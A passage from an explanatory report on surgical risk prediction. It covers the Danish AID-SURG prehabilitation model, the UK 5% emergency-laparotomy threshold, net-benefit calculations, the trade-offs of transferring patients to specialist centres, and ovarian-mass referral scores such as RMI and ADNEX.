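About 37 of the 194 patients had a serious complication, compared with about 54 expected at the earlier rate. That is 17 fewer, or one for every 11 patients treated. With only 194 patients, the true rate under the new programme could plausibly be from about 14% to 25%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the real improvement could be as small as three percentage points.

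The University of Copenhagen also reports a 35% fall in readmissions and estimates that the programme could free up about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient. The sickest patients seemed to benefit most, as would be expected with prehabilitation, though the researchers describe this only as a trend.

AID-SURG groups patients by their predicted risk of dying within a year, but the care packages are meant to reduce complications. *Prediction of 30-day, 90-day, and 1-year mortality after colorectal cancer surgery* built a separate model from the records of 57,521 Danish patients, of whom 4.5% died within 30 days and 12.8% within a year. About two thirds of the deaths came after the first month, and cancer probably caused many of them. Those records include emergency and palliative operations, so the share may differ for the planned operations that AID-SURG covers. Still, a strong, active woman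 with advanced cancer could be placed in group D and receive weeks of training she hardly needs. A model that predicted complications might be better for selecting patients for prehabilitation.

### Whether the model or the packages made the difference

Unlike the earlier patients, the 194 were sorted by a model and received the new packages. Nikitaras and colleagues point out that the study cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The hospital might have had the same results if surgeons had assigned the groups themselves, or if everyone had received the most intensive package.

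A hospital may also gain an experienced surgeon, start using a new technique or begin to receive fitter patients between treating the first group and the second. Statistical adjustment can allow for recorded differences in age and illness, but not for improvements in how a ward is run.

The simulated team meetings described earlier allow a rough estimate of how much the model itself could have contributed. Teams that could not see the model's risk group chose the same group in 41 of 48 decisions. If surgeons at Zealand had agreed with the model that often, they would have chosen a different package from the model's for about 28 of the 194 patients. At the earlier rate, eight of those 28 would have had a serious complication. Even if the model's choice of package had prevented all eight complications, that would be less than half of the 17.

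So the packages, or other changes at the hospital, probably account for most of the improvement. This conclusion relies on simulations in which full teams discussed unusually difficult patients, and a surgeon working alone in clinic might disagree with the model more often. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that the model's label on the screen reminds busy staff to start a package they would otherwise forget, although a printed checklist might do that just as well.

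A better comparison would give both groups of patients the same packages and change only who assigns them. The Danish group has planned a randomised trial with this design, called AIDPRO-CRC, according to the Danish medical journal Ugeskriftet.

### The 5% rule in emergency surgery

A patient with a perforated bowel has no time for prehabilitation, so the main decisions are how soon to operate, who operates and where the patient goes afterwards. British hospitals base much of this on one threshold. *Beyond high-risk* (2023) defines a patient who needs an emergency laparotomy as high-risk if the predicted risk of death within 30 days is 5% or more. High-risk patients should have a consultant surgeon and a consultant anaesthetist in the operating theatre, then go straight to critical care, which includes intensive care.

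The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit checks whether hospitals match care to predicted risk. Since 2023, its own risk score has used 13 facts about the patient instead of 22. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2025) covers 23,560 patients admitted in England and Wales between April 2023 and April 2024.

| Standard | Patients it applies to | How often hospitals met it |
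|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before surgery | All | 81.3% |
| Second risk assessment after surgery | All | 69.3% |
| Consultant surgeon in theatre | High-risk | 96.4% |
| Consultant anaesthetist in theatre | High-risk | 92.3% |
| Direct admission to critical care | High-risk | 77.6% |
| Review by a specialist in older people's care | Aged 80 or over, or frail and 65 or over | 35.5% |
| In theatre within six hours of reaching hospital | Most urgent suspected conditions | 8.4% |

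Risk assessment is far more common in the UK than in the South Australian hospitals that Hewitt and colleagues studied, where only 10% of patients had one recorded in their notes. But patients identified as high-risk do not always receive the care they should. Hospitals nearly always provide a consultant surgeon. A critical care bed is harder to provide, because the UK has fewer of them than comparable countries and emergency patients compete for them with other patients.

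The audit counted 52.9% of patients as high-risk, using a wider definition than the 5% score. It includes frail patients over 65, anyone whom clinicians judge to be high-risk, and anyone without a risk assessment. Including the last group is sensible because a hospital could otherwise improve its figures by not calculating scores. Missing assessments are also a bad sign, since 11.2% of patients aged 65 or over without a frailty assessment died, about twice the rate for those assessed as not frail.

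The second assessment matters because surgeons often find something different from what they expected. Before surgery, doctors suspected one of the most urgent conditions in 70.1% of patients, but surgeons found one in only 37.6%. A critical care bed booked on the first estimate may be unnecessary, and a patient who seemed safe for the ward may need one.

Guest, Corp and colleagues note in *Does Critical Care Admission after Emergency Laparotomy Matter?* that there is relatively little evidence on the benefits of critical care admission, even though it is a national measure of quality. In the audit, 16.5% of high-risk patients went to an ordinary ward, and between 4% and 5% of them died. The death rate for all patients in the audit was higher, at 8.1%, but staff presumably sent the high-risk patients who looked least ill to the ward, so the difference doesn't show that critical care is unnecessary.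 The Royal College of Anaesthetists has asked for research on patients close to the boundary between risk categories, for whom the decision is hardest.

The high-risk label also covers very different patients. *Beyond high-risk* points out that the audit puts people with a 5% risk of death in the same category as people with a 50% risk. A thesis, *An exploration of futility and extreme risk in emergency laparotomy*, looked separately at patients with a predicted risk of 50% or more. Their rate of unplanned return to theatre was 40% higher than that of other high-risk patients, and they stayed in hospital more than twice as long. Before such an operation, the family needs to hear about the weeks of intensive care that may follow, a conversation that the family of a patient with a 6% risk may not need.

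Deaths within 30 days fell from 11.7% in the audit's first year to 9.0% in the ninth and 8.1% in the tenth. The College estimates that this means about 1,150 fewer deaths a year. The eleventh report, published in October 2026, covers more than 21,000 patients and again gives a rate of 8.1%, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Emergency laparotomy* (2026).

Nobody can say how much of the national fall is due to the 5% rule, because over those ten years hospitals also changed their scanning, antibiotics and care of older patients. AID-SURG has the same problem on a smaller scale. Individual hospitals' results don't show the rule's effect either. *Stockport NHS emergency abdominal surgery confirmed as among the safest* (Granger, 2026) reports a survival rate of 98.4% at Stepping Hill Hospital, which did 158 of these operations in 2024/25. At the national death rate, about 13 of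 those patients would have died. The hospital credits teamwork from the emergency department through to the surgical wards, and its figures don't show how much the risk score helped.

### Choosing a threshold with net benefit

The 5% rule and AID-SURG's groups both depend on thresholds that people chose. Net benefit is a way to check whether acting on a model's estimates at a given threshold does more good than treating everyone or no one.

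Clinicians first decide how many unnecessary treatments they would accept in order to give one that is needed. Suppose a department is considering a prehabilitation course. If it would put nine patients who don't need the course through it to reach one who would otherwise have a complication, it should treat anyone with at least a one in ten chance of a complication. Its threshold is 10%. The formula uses the same exchange rate:

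net benefit = true positives per patient − false positives per patient × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 120 have a complication. A 10% risk threshold flags 300 of the 1,000, of whom 80 have the complication (true positives) and 220 don't (false positives).

- There are 80 true positives, or 0.080 per patient.
- There are 220 false positives, or 0.220 per patient.
- The exchange rate is 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111, so each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive.
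- The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.220 × 0.111 = 0.056.

Treating all 1,000 patients would reach all 120 who have complications, but 880 others would take the course unnecessarily. The net benefit would be 0.120 − 0.880 × 0.111 = 0.022. Treating nobody would have a net benefit of zero. The model is therefore the best of the three options.

Using the model instead of treating everyone spares 660 patients an unnecessary course but misses 40 who needed one. If missing one of these patients is as bad as giving nine unnecessary courses, the 40 misses offset 360 of the courses saved. Using the model is therefore equivalent to avoiding 300 unnecessary courses without missing anyone.

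The answer can change with the treatment. In the table, the department uses the same model and the same 1,000 patients to plan three kinds of care.

| Care | Unnecessary treatments accepted for each needed one | Threshold | Flagged (with complications) | Net benefit of using the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercises at home | 49 | 2% | 800 (118) | 0.104 | 0.102 |
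| Prehabilitation course | 9 | 10% | 300 (80) | 0.056 | 0.022 |
| Reserved intensive care bed | 3 | 25% | 80 (36) | 0.021 | −0.173 |

Using the model to decide which patients should do breathing exercises is hardly better than giving every patient a leaflet about them, which needs no data entry. Reserving an intensive care bed for every patient would do much more harm than good, but using the model to decide who gets one is still slightly better than reserving none.

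Clinicians have to set the threshold from the harms and costs of the treatment. Net benefit is highest at the 2% threshold only because each unnecessary treatment counts for so little there, so the department should not choose 2% on that basis. Once the threshold is set, the options compared at it should include the surgeons' own choice of patients, since few departments would treat everyone or no one.

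For the 5% rule, the formula gives an exchange rate of 19 to 1. Of 20 patients at exactly 5% risk, one would be expected to die, so the rule accepts giving critical care beds to 19 patients who would survive in order to give one to the patient who would die. Critical care may not save that patient. If it saved one in five of those who would otherwise die, hospitals would need to give beds to 100 patients at this level of risk to save one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who else needs the beds, and net benefit does not account for a shortage. A hospital with too few beds needs a higher threshold or some way of judging who would gain most from critical care.

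Net benefit also depends on calibration. If the model predicted double each patient's real risk, a 10% threshold would flag everyone whose real risk was 5% or more. In the prehabilitation example, the model might then flag 750 patients instead of 300, and 116 of the 750 would have complications. The AUROC would not change, but net benefit would fall from 0.056 to 0.046, and the department would have to run two and a half times as many courses.

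## Weighing a transfer to a specialist centre

A team worried about a patient's predicted risk can add care at its own hospital or send the patient to a specialist centre. A transfer helps only if the centre lowers the risk by more than the move raises it. A risk model can estimate the patient's risk at the local hospital, but the team also needs to know how much better the centre's results are for similar patients and how much harm the move is likely to do.

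### Why results differ between hospitals

Hospitals differ both in how often their patients have complications and in how often those patients die of them. The second rate, called failure to rescue, is the share of patients with a serious complication who die. If a join in the bowel leaks on the fifth night after surgery, the patient's survival may depend on whether a nurse notices before morning and whether anyone in the hospital can drain the infection.

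*Clinical Outcomes, Costs, and Value of Surgery Among Older Patients* (Altaf, Woldesenbet and colleagues, 2024) compared colon cancer surgery at the 50 American cancer hospitals ranked highest by US News and World Report with surgery at unranked ones. It matched 13,650 patients from the ranked hospitals to similar patients elsewhere. Within 30 days, 2.1% died at the ranked hospitals and 3.7% at the others. Among patients with complications, 6.6% died at the ranked hospitals and 10.5% at the others. Both groups of hospitals used intensive care about equally often, so greater use of it does not explain the lower death rates at the ranked hospitals.

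Pancreas surgery shows a similar pattern. In *Hospital-Level Determinants of Mortality After Pancreas Surgery*, Hidalgo Salinas, Tinguely and colleagues (2026) linked the outcomes of 2,928 patients in 60 countries to a survey of their hospitals' resources. Patients at hospitals doing more than 55 pancreas operations a year had 27% lower odds of dying within 90 days, but were just as likely to have major complications.

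Six resources were also associated with fewer deaths, regardless of the hospital's volume. They included enough nurses, staff trained to manage complications, and on-site specialists who can drain an abscess or stop bleeding without open surgery. Each additional resource was associated with 12% lower odds of death. These data came from surgeons reporting on their own hospitals. Because the researchers tested 20 factors, one or two of the six may also be chance findings.

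The number of operations a hospital performs (its volume) is only a rough guide to its quality. *Risk-adjusted mortality rates outperform volume as a quality proxy in surgical oncology* used data on 158,079 patients at 974 German hospitals. At least half of the high-volume hospitals were not in the low-mortality group. In the study's model, saving one life took 47 transfers to high-volume hospitals but only 32 to hospitals with low risk-adjusted death rates.

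Death rates can also mislead. *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) compared 61 Swiss hospitals. After adjustment for patients' recorded illnesses, the odds of dying from a complication were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. A patient with the national average risk of 18% would have a risk of roughly 11% at the best hospital and 28% at the worst.

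Hospitals that took in more transferred patients tended to have worse results, probably because those patients were sicker in ways the records did not show. A local surgeon who used a ranking based on these results to choose where to send a patient might avoid a good hospital because it accepts sicker patients.

### Which operations differ most

Outcomes differ most between hospitals for complex operations that few of them do often. *Centralized Surgical Care Significantly Improves Patient Outcomes, System Performance* (DuCoin, 2026) summarises a review of hospital groups that concentrated surgery at fewer sites. Deaths fell by 15% to 40%, or one to three percentage points, mostly after cancer, bowel, liver and pancreas surgery. Outcomes of simple operations hardly changed.

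Congenital heart surgery in Korea shows one of the widest gaps, according to *Hospital Surgical Volume and Regional Disparities in Congenital Heart Surgery Outcomes* (2026). *Impact of Patient Income and Insurance on Postoperative Mortality After Total Pancreatectomy* (2025) gives figures for removal of the whole pancreas, and *Regionalization of Hip Fracture Care in Five High‐Income Countries* (2025) gives them for hip fracture, a common emergency.

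| Operation or condition | Deaths at low-volume hospitals | Deaths at high-volume hospitals | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital heart surgery, riskiest operations (Korea) | 23.2% | 3.6% | 30 days |
| Removal of the whole pancreas | 10.0% | 5.8% | 90 days |
| All pancreas surgery (60 countries) | 10.9% | 8.2% | 90 days |
| Hip fracture (Canada) | 9.3% | 7.4% | 30 days |
| Hip fracture (United States) | 8.4% | 7.4% | 30 days |
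| Hip fracture (Netherlands) | 11.1% | 12.1% | 30 days |

The studies define high volume differently, and the Korean data go back to 2002, so the sizes of the gaps are only roughly comparable. *Hospital and surgeon volume versus outcomes after colorectal cancer surgery*, a 2026 review, found that the odds of death after bowel cancer surgery were about a quarter lower at high-volume hospitals.

### What a transfer costs

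In an emergency, the main drawback of a transfer is delay. The American College of Surgeons' *Bypassing Closest Hospital for Emergency General Surgery Linked to Increased Complications* (2026) reports on 22,902 patients in five American states. About one in nine had travelled at least ten miles past the nearest hospital that could operate. Their odds of arriving with advanced disease, such as a burst appendix, were 22% higher, and their odds of complications 12% higher. Some may have gone further because they already felt very ill, so the journey may not explain all of the difference.

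Patients reach a specialist centre later if they go to another hospital first. In *Impact of Admission Route on In-Hospital Mortality* (2026), a study of severe head injuries at a Korean trauma centre, the median time from injury to arrival was 44 minutes for patients who came directly and 219 minutes for transferred patients. Patients can also deteriorate during the transfer, and staff can lose or garble information when they hand over care.

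Nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths transfers cause. The lower death rate among transferred patients in the Korean study (26.7%, compared with 40.8% of those who came directly) does not show that transfer is safe. On arrival, 14.7% of the direct group had no measurable blood pressure, compared with 1.2% of the transferred group. Patients that ill who went to another hospital first probably died there or were never transferred, so they are missing from the trauma centre's figures.

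Soliman, Alenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes of Patients Transferred to Tertiary Center by Life-Saving System*, dealt with part of this problem by matching 328 transferred patients at a Saudi hospital to 656 similar patients admitted directly to intensive care. Death rates did not differ between the two groups. But a local doctor needs to know what would have happened to the 328 if they had not been transferred. To answer that, a study would have to follow patients from the moment of the decision and include those who never moved.

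For a planned operation, the journey is fairly safe, and the drawbacks come later. Patients who travelled further for pancreatic cancer surgery were less likely to receive chemotherapy afterwards, according to *Association Between Fragmentation of Care and Delivery of Adjuvant Chemotherapy* (2025). Family and friends may be unable to visit often. A patient who develops a fever after going home may go to the local hospital, where nobody knows the details of the operation.

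*The 'hub' model for colorectal surgery* (2025) cites an American study of more than 20,000 patients. Among patients readmitted after planned bowel surgery, mortality was 2.8 times as high if a different surgeon at a different hospital treated them. The sickest patients may go to the nearest hospital, which would exaggerate the effect.

Transfers also have drawbacks for hospitals. A transferred patient takes a bed at the specialist centre that someone else may need more, and the local surgeons get less practice. *ASO Author Reflections* (2025) warns that rural surgeons may lose skills if even simple cancer operations move to large centres, and that some patients will go without treatment rather than travel.

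Japanese figures suggest that transferring high-risk patients could harm those who stay. In *Hospital Volume and Operative Mortality in Pancreaticoduodenectomy and Hepatectomy* (2026), hospitals that removed the head of the pancreas 20 to 29 times a year had about the same death rates as those doing 30 to 49, but those doing 19 or fewer had 55% higher odds of death. If practice explains that difference, a hospital that does 24 of these operations a year and transfers its six riskiest patients could make surgery more dangerous for the other 18.

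### Calculating whether a transfer helps

Suppose a specialist centre cuts a patient's risk of death by 30% and the transfer adds 0.6 percentage points. Both figures are illustrative.

net reduction in risk = 0.30 × risk at the local hospital − 0.6 percentage points

| Risk at the local hospital | Reduction at the centre | Added by the transfer | Net effect of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | Costs 0.3 points |
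| 1.5% | 0.45 points | 0.6 points | Costs 0.15 points |
| 2% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points | Breaks even |
| 3% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | Saves 0.3 points |
| 10% | 3.0 points | 0.6 points | Saves 2.4 points |

Of 1,000 patients with a 10% risk of death at the local hospital, 100 would die if treated there and 76 if transferred to the centre. Of 1,000 patients with a 1% risk, 10 would die if treated locally and 13 if transferred.

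Poor calibration can lead a team to the wrong conclusion about whether a transfer would help. If a model predicts a 3% risk for a patient whose true risk is 1.5%, the team will expect the transfer to lower the patient's overall risk by 0.3 percentage points, when it would actually raise it by 0.15.

The break-even risk is the risk added by the transfer divided by the relative reduction in risk at the centre. It is sensitive to both figures. The table below uses the 15% to 40% range that DuCoin reports for the relative reduction, with three illustrative values for the added risk.

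| Added by the transfer | Break-even if the centre cuts risk by 15% | By 30% | By 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (planned, by car) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.6 points | 4% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2 points (unstable, by ambulance) | 13% | 7% | 5% |

A single referral threshold for planned and emergency patients would therefore be wrong for at least one of the groups. The 74-year-old woman with bowel cancer has two weeks before her operation and could travel by car. With a 4% risk at her local hospital, a 30% reduction at the centre would lower her risk by 1.2 percentage points. Going there would add 0.1 points, leaving an overall reduction of 1.1 points.

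However, the ACS calculator's 4% is not specific to her hospital. If her surgeon's department already does as well as the specialist centre, travelling to the centre would not reduce her risk.

The formula also doesn't account for the centre's limited number of beds. If a patient with a 3% risk takes the last bed the day before a patient with a 10% risk needs it, the first patient gains 0.3 points and the second misses out on a gain of 2.4 points.

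### Whether the highest-risk patients gain most

The formula assumes that the centre cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion, so the highest-risk patients gain most. Altaf and colleagues divided their matched patients into five groups by predicted risk, so that assumption can be tested.

| Predicted risk | Deaths at unranked hospitals | Deaths at ranked hospitals | Difference | Relative reduction |
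|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.82% | 0.29% | 0.53 points | 65% |
| Second | 1.93% | 0.87% | 1.06 points | 55% |
| Third | 2.67% | 1.67% | 1.00 points | 37% |
| Fourth | 6.39% | 3.65% | 2.74 points | 43% |
| Highest fifth | 11.84% | 7.59% | 4.25 points | 36% |

The highest-risk patients gained the most in percentage points, but their proportional reduction was smaller than the 65% in the lowest-risk group. With a 65% reduction, the difference for them would have been 7.7 points. Some of the sickest patients presumably die of conditions that a better hospital cannot do much about.

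An earlier study, *High-volume hospitals are associated with lower mortality* by Ogola, Crandall and colleagues, used American records from 2013 representing about 3 million patients with emergency surgical conditions. Among patients with a predicted risk of death of 4% or more, 7.7% died at high-volume hospitals and 10.2% at low-volume ones. Below 4%, the death rate was slightly higher at high-volume hospitals (0.8% compared with 0.5%). More than 90% of patients were below this threshold, so most had no evident reason to be transferred.

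Ogola and colleagues estimate that transferring the high-risk patients from low-volume hospitals could have prevented 1,002 deaths. About 40,700 patients would have had to move, or 41 for each death prevented. They assume that the transfer itself is harmless. If it raised the patients' risk of death by 0.6 percentage points, it would cause about 244 deaths, and the net number prevented would fall to about 760.

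These are averages, and two patients with the same predicted risk can benefit very differently from a transfer. Suppose two men each have a 10% risk at the local hospital. One needs a difficult pancreas operation, and nearly all his risk comes from leaks and bleeding. The other needs a routine bowel operation but has severe lung disease, which accounts for nine of the ten percentage points.

If the centre prevents 30% of deaths from surgical complications but none from lung disease, the first man's risk falls by 3 points and the second's by only 0.3. After allowing 0.6 points for the transfer, the first man's risk is 2.4 points lower overall and the second's is 0.3 points higher, the same result as for a patient with a 1% risk. A model that reports only the total risk gives the same figure for both men, so the surgeon has to ask what is most likely to kill each patient and whether the centre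 treats it better. The second man might benefit, for instance, if the centre has a specialist breathing unit.

Frail patients may also suffer more from a transfer. *Is level 1 trauma care necessary for all severely injured older patients?* (2025) examined 10,899 severely injured Dutch patients aged 70 and over. The odds of death were 41% lower outside the major trauma centres. The other hospitals received patients with less severe injuries, so the difference does not show that major centres did harm, but it also does not support transferring every severely injured older patient.

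### Studies of selective referral

Selective referral means sending only the patients likely to benefit to a specialist centre. *Development and Validation of a Methodology to Reduce Mortality* (2017) describes how one American hospital for military veterans tried this with a risk calculator. The hospital offered patients referral to a larger hospital if their predicted risk of dying within 30 days of planned surgery was above 3.3%. Of 565 patients, 90 were above this threshold and 60 agreed to go. The calculator predicted 16 deaths among those 60, but four died.

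Twelve fewer deaths than predicted is too large a difference to put down to chance, but it does not prove that referral saved 12 lives. The calculator may have overpredicted, as it also predicted four deaths among the patients below the threshold and none occurred. A fair test would compare the 60 referred patients with similar patients who had surgery at the original hospital.

The study also forecast a 73% fall in deaths at the referring hospital, but referring high-risk patients improves a hospital's mortality figures, as does refusing to operate on them. The useful measure is deaths among all 565 patients, wherever they had their operations.

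The better hospital is sometimes closer. In *Local Referral of High-risk Patients to High-quality Hospitals*, Smith, Shubeck and colleagues (2020) studied older Americans having planned joint, bowel or lung surgery. A quarter of the high-risk patients went to a hospital with a high complication rate even though one with a low rate was available in the same area. About 45% of the high-risk patients at hospitals with high complication rates could have travelled a shorter distance to one with a low rate.

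Finn, Wirtalla and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Simulated Outcomes of Colorectal Cancer Surgery*, estimated what would happen if every patient went to the best hospital within 30 miles. They used the 2016–2018 results of Florida hospitals to predict outcomes for 5,000 patients who had planned surgery for bowel tumours in 2019. About 61% had a better option than the hospital they chose. Sending them there would have lowered the average predicted risk of death from 0.91% to 0.67% and added less than two miles of travel.

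The simulated moves avoided about one death for every 255 patients who changed hospital, a reduction in risk of about 0.4 percentage points. If transferring a patient added 0.6 points of risk, the moves would do more harm than good on average, but choosing a different hospital before admission adds almost no risk. The simulated patients often moved from large hospitals to smaller ones, so the best local hospital was not always the obvious referral centre.

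### The Pennsylvania simulation

In *Machine learning-based prediction of adverse events following colorectal resection*, Goldberg, Horn and colleagues (2026), also at the University of Pennsylvania, later matched patients to individual surgeons as well as hospitals. They used data on 4,689 bowel operations in one academic system between 2018 and 2024. A third of the patients (33.3%) had at least one complication. They trained a model on facts about both patients and surgeons, then simulated reassigning each patient to the surgeon and hospital with the best predicted result.

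In the simulations, complications fell by a net 4.6 percentage points, and by 6.9% with reassignment to the optimal pair. The 4.6-point fall would mean about one patient in 22 avoiding a complication, a larger benefit than most prehabilitation programmes could be expected to bring. The surgeon's identity was among the strongest predictors, as it was in the Florida data when Ren and colleagues added it.

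One reason to expect less in practice is that the model explained only a small part of why some patients had complications and others did not. Its scaled Brier score was 0.11, where 0 means no better than giving every patient the average risk and 1 means perfect prediction.

Choosing the surgeon with the best past results also favours lucky surgeons. Suppose ten surgeons are equally good, with a true complication rate of 33%, and each has done 50 operations. By chance alone, the best record among them would typically show a rate of about 23%. A simulation that treated this as the surgeon's true rate would predict that sending everyone to that surgeon would cut complications by ten percentage points, when it would actually make no difference. Statistical methods can shrink extreme records towards the average, but only reassigning patients and counting their complications can reliably show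 whether results improve.

The best surgeon also has a limited number of operating days. If the wait grew from two weeks to eight, some patients' cancers would progress. Every patient in the simulation was already within one academic system, so it provides little evidence about moving someone from an independent local hospital.

### Two patients in the simulated team meetings

The AID-SIM-2 meetings in Denmark and Norway offer a small test of whether predicted risk determines who gets referred. Teams disagreed about whether to send two of the 24 patients to a "T4 center", a hospital that specialises in tumours that have grown right through the bowel wall or into nearby organs. The table shows each team's recommendation and the risk group it chose.

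| Centre | Patient 18 (model: group C) | Patient 25 (model: group D) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chemotherapy and referral (C) | Operation, no referral (C) |
| B | Chemotherapy and referral (C) | Referral (D) |
| C | Operation, no referral (C) | Operation, no referral (D) |
| D | Referral (C) | Operation, no referral (C) |

All four teams put patient 18 in group C, with a 5% to 15% risk of dying within a year, yet three chose to refer the patient and one planned to operate. Patient 25 was in the model's highest risk group, but only one team chose to refer. If predicted risk had driven the decision, patient 25 should have had more referrals than patient 18.

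Seeing the model's group does not explain the pattern either. Centres B and D saw it for both patients, but they agreed on referring patient 18 and disagreed about patient 25.

Bräuner and colleagues do not give the teams' reasons, but the recommendations suggest some. Centre C's plan for patient 18 included removing tissue in front of the lower spine, which suggests a tumour close to structures that many bowel surgeons would rather not operate near. Centre C planned to treat both patients itself and centre B referred both, so local skills, or confidence in them, probably mattered. The centres also saw each patient's details in different formats, which could have affected their choices.

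AID-SURG predicts death within a year, which may have been the wrong outcome to predict for this decision. Teams send patients to a T4 centre largely because its surgeons are more likely to remove the whole tumour, and many patients whose surgeons leave some tumour behind will live longer than a year. A more useful model would estimate the chance of complete removal at each hospital.

### How clinicians decide without a model

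Most transfer decisions involve no risk model. In *Decision-making in interhospital transfer of traumatic brain injury patients* (2025), neurosurgeons and surgeons at general hospitals said that a registrar usually phones the specialist centre after the first scan. The registrar may want advice or backing to keep the patient. One neurosurgeon said the decision depended on "whether the injury is too mild or too severe". That is a better rule than transferring everyone above a certain risk, because it also excludes patients who are too ill to benefit.

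Duty and habit also affect transfer decisions. *Obligated To Say “Yes”* (2026) is based on interviews with 16 American emergency physicians about transferring patients who were close to death. Physicians at the receiving hospital felt an obligation to hospitals with fewer resources. The trauma surgeons and neurosurgeons who might have judged whether an operation could help rarely joined the transfer calls.

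Hospitals don't always transfer patients to the hospitals with the best results. Teng, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Hospital Characteristics and Interhospital Transfer Patterns*, traced the transfers of 80,307 adults with emergency surgical conditions. The patients consistently went to high-volume hospitals with more resources, but not necessarily to those that had lower death rates or were better at saving patients who developed complications. A hospital's death rate is harder for a referring doctor to find out than its number of beds.

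Trauma care has clear guidelines on transfer, but 70% to 80% of patients with moderate to severe injuries whom doctors assess at a non-trauma centre do not get the recommended transfer, according to *Testing a videogame intervention to recalibrate physician heuristics in trauma triage*. One explanation is that doctors compare each patient with their mental picture of a severe injury. Severe injuries are uncommon at these hospitals and seldom look typical, according to *Defining the representativeness heuristic in trauma triage*. For example, an 80-year-old who fell in her kitchen may be bleeding internally without resembling the victim of a car crash.

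In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, 168 emergency physicians each judged 30 written cases. They were only slightly more likely to transfer a patient when the guidelines recommended it, so they departed from the guidelines partly because they had trouble telling which patients to transfer. Doctors also transfer patients who don't need it. *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers* (2024) identified 14,557 people with minor injuries whom hospitals had sent to trauma centres.

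Urging doctors to transfer patients more readily would send more people with severe injuries to specialist centres, but also more people with minor ones. To miss fewer severe injuries while also transferring fewer minor ones, doctors need to distinguish the two groups better. A model could help if it ranked patients by severity more accurately than the doctor on duty and used only information available in the first hour.

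## Referral rules that already use predicted risk

Gynaecologists in England refer a woman with an ovarian mass to a cancer centre when a score calculated from her scan, blood test and menopausal status reaches 250. This referral follows a written rule, whereas most of the transfer decisions described so far depend on a phone call and a doctor's impression. Researchers have built similar tools for early labour, bleeding around the brain and epilepsy. They have also built tools that identify low-risk patients whom a smaller hospital could treat.

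Most of these tools estimate the chance that a patient has the condition a specialist treats, or that a specialist would accept the referral. Few predict death after surgery. In the table, "live" means clinicians could see the tool's result while deciding what to do.

| Tool | Decision it informs | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of Malignancy Index | Referral of an ovarian mass to a cancer centre | Already in routine use |
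| ADNEX | Referral of an ovarian mass to a cancer centre | Alongside routine care in 23 hospitals, then live in two clinics |
| AI reading of ultrasound images | Second opinion from an expert on an ovarian mass | Past images |
| QUiPP | Admission or transfer of a woman with signs of early labour | Live, in a randomised trial |
| ANCHOR | Neurosurgical referral for a bleed around the brain | Past referrals |
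| Program that reads epilepsy clinic notes | Referral for possible brain surgery | Live, in a randomised trial |
| Hip and knee replacement model | Surgery at a hub for low-risk patients | Past patients |
| Rural hospital model | Transfer from a busy hospital to a small one | Past patients, then live at pilot sites |

### Scoring an ovarian mass

Doctors usually have to choose a hospital before they know whether an ovarian mass is cancer, because taking a sample can spread a tumour. A local gynaecologist can remove a harmless cyst through small cuts or leave it alone. Cancer needs a different operation, and women survive longer when a specialist cancer surgeon does it. The break-even calculation for a transfer must therefore also include the chance that the woman here has cancer.

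The Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI) is the older of the two main scores. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, recommends it. NICE's *Tests in secondary care to identify people at high risk* (2017) gives the formula:

RMI = U × M × CA125

- U comes from the ultrasound scan. The mass gets one point for each of five features: several compartments, solid areas, signs of spread, fluid in the abdomen, and masses on both sides. U is 0 for no points, 1 for one point and 3 for two or more.
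- M is 1 before the menopause and 3 after it.
- CA125 is the blood level of a protein that often rises in ovarian cancer.

Suppose two women each have a mass with several compartments and solid areas, and a CA125 of 60. The woman who still has periods scores 3 × 1 × 60 = 180 and stays with the local gynaecologist. The woman past the menopause scores 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 and goes to the cancer centre.

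Dividing 250 by the other two numbers gives the CA125 level at which each woman would qualify.

| Suspicious features on the scan | CA125 needed before the menopause | CA125 needed after the menopause |
|---|---|---|
| None | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| One | 250 | 84 |
| Two or more | 84 | 28 |

Younger women therefore need a high CA125 blood test result to qualify for referral. However, *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* (Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test identifies only about half of early-stage ovarian cancers. Endometriosis and fibroids, which are not cancers, can also raise CA125.

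The RMI is also a score, not a percentage risk. *Mixed-methods evaluation of the implementation of IOTA-ADNEX ultrasound triage* (Do, Crisp and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual interpretation that a score above 250 means about a 70% chance of cancer. But in Sundar and colleagues' main group of premenopausal women, only 48% of those who scored above 250 had ovarian cancer.

ADNEX (Assessment of Different Neoplasias in the Adnexa) does give a percentage. The International Ovarian Tumour Analysis group published it in 2014, using data from 5,909 patients. Its inputs are:

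- the woman's age, her CA125 and the type of hospital
- the width of the mass and how much of it is solid
- whether it has more than ten compartments, and how many small growths project into it
- whether it casts shadows on the scan, and whether there is fluid in the abdomen.

ADNEX estimates the chance that the mass is benign and divides the remaining probability among borderline tumours (which have little effect on survival), early cancer, advanced cancer, and cancer that has spread from elsewhere in the body. A surgeon can plan very different operations for a 15% risk that is mostly borderline tumour and a 15% risk that is mostly advanced cancer.

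The type of hospital is an unusual input. A mass is more likely to be cancer at a cancer centre because other doctors refer their worrying cases there, so the same woman with the same scan gets a higher risk estimate at a centre than at a local hospital. This works like a simple version of recalibration, with only two categories of hospital.

Doctors commonly use a predicted risk of 10% as the threshold for referral, and sometimes 3%. When a patient's estimate is close to either threshold, using a different model could change the decision. The 59,400 ovarian models described earlier often gave the same woman estimates both above and below 10%.

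### Which threshold the guidelines use

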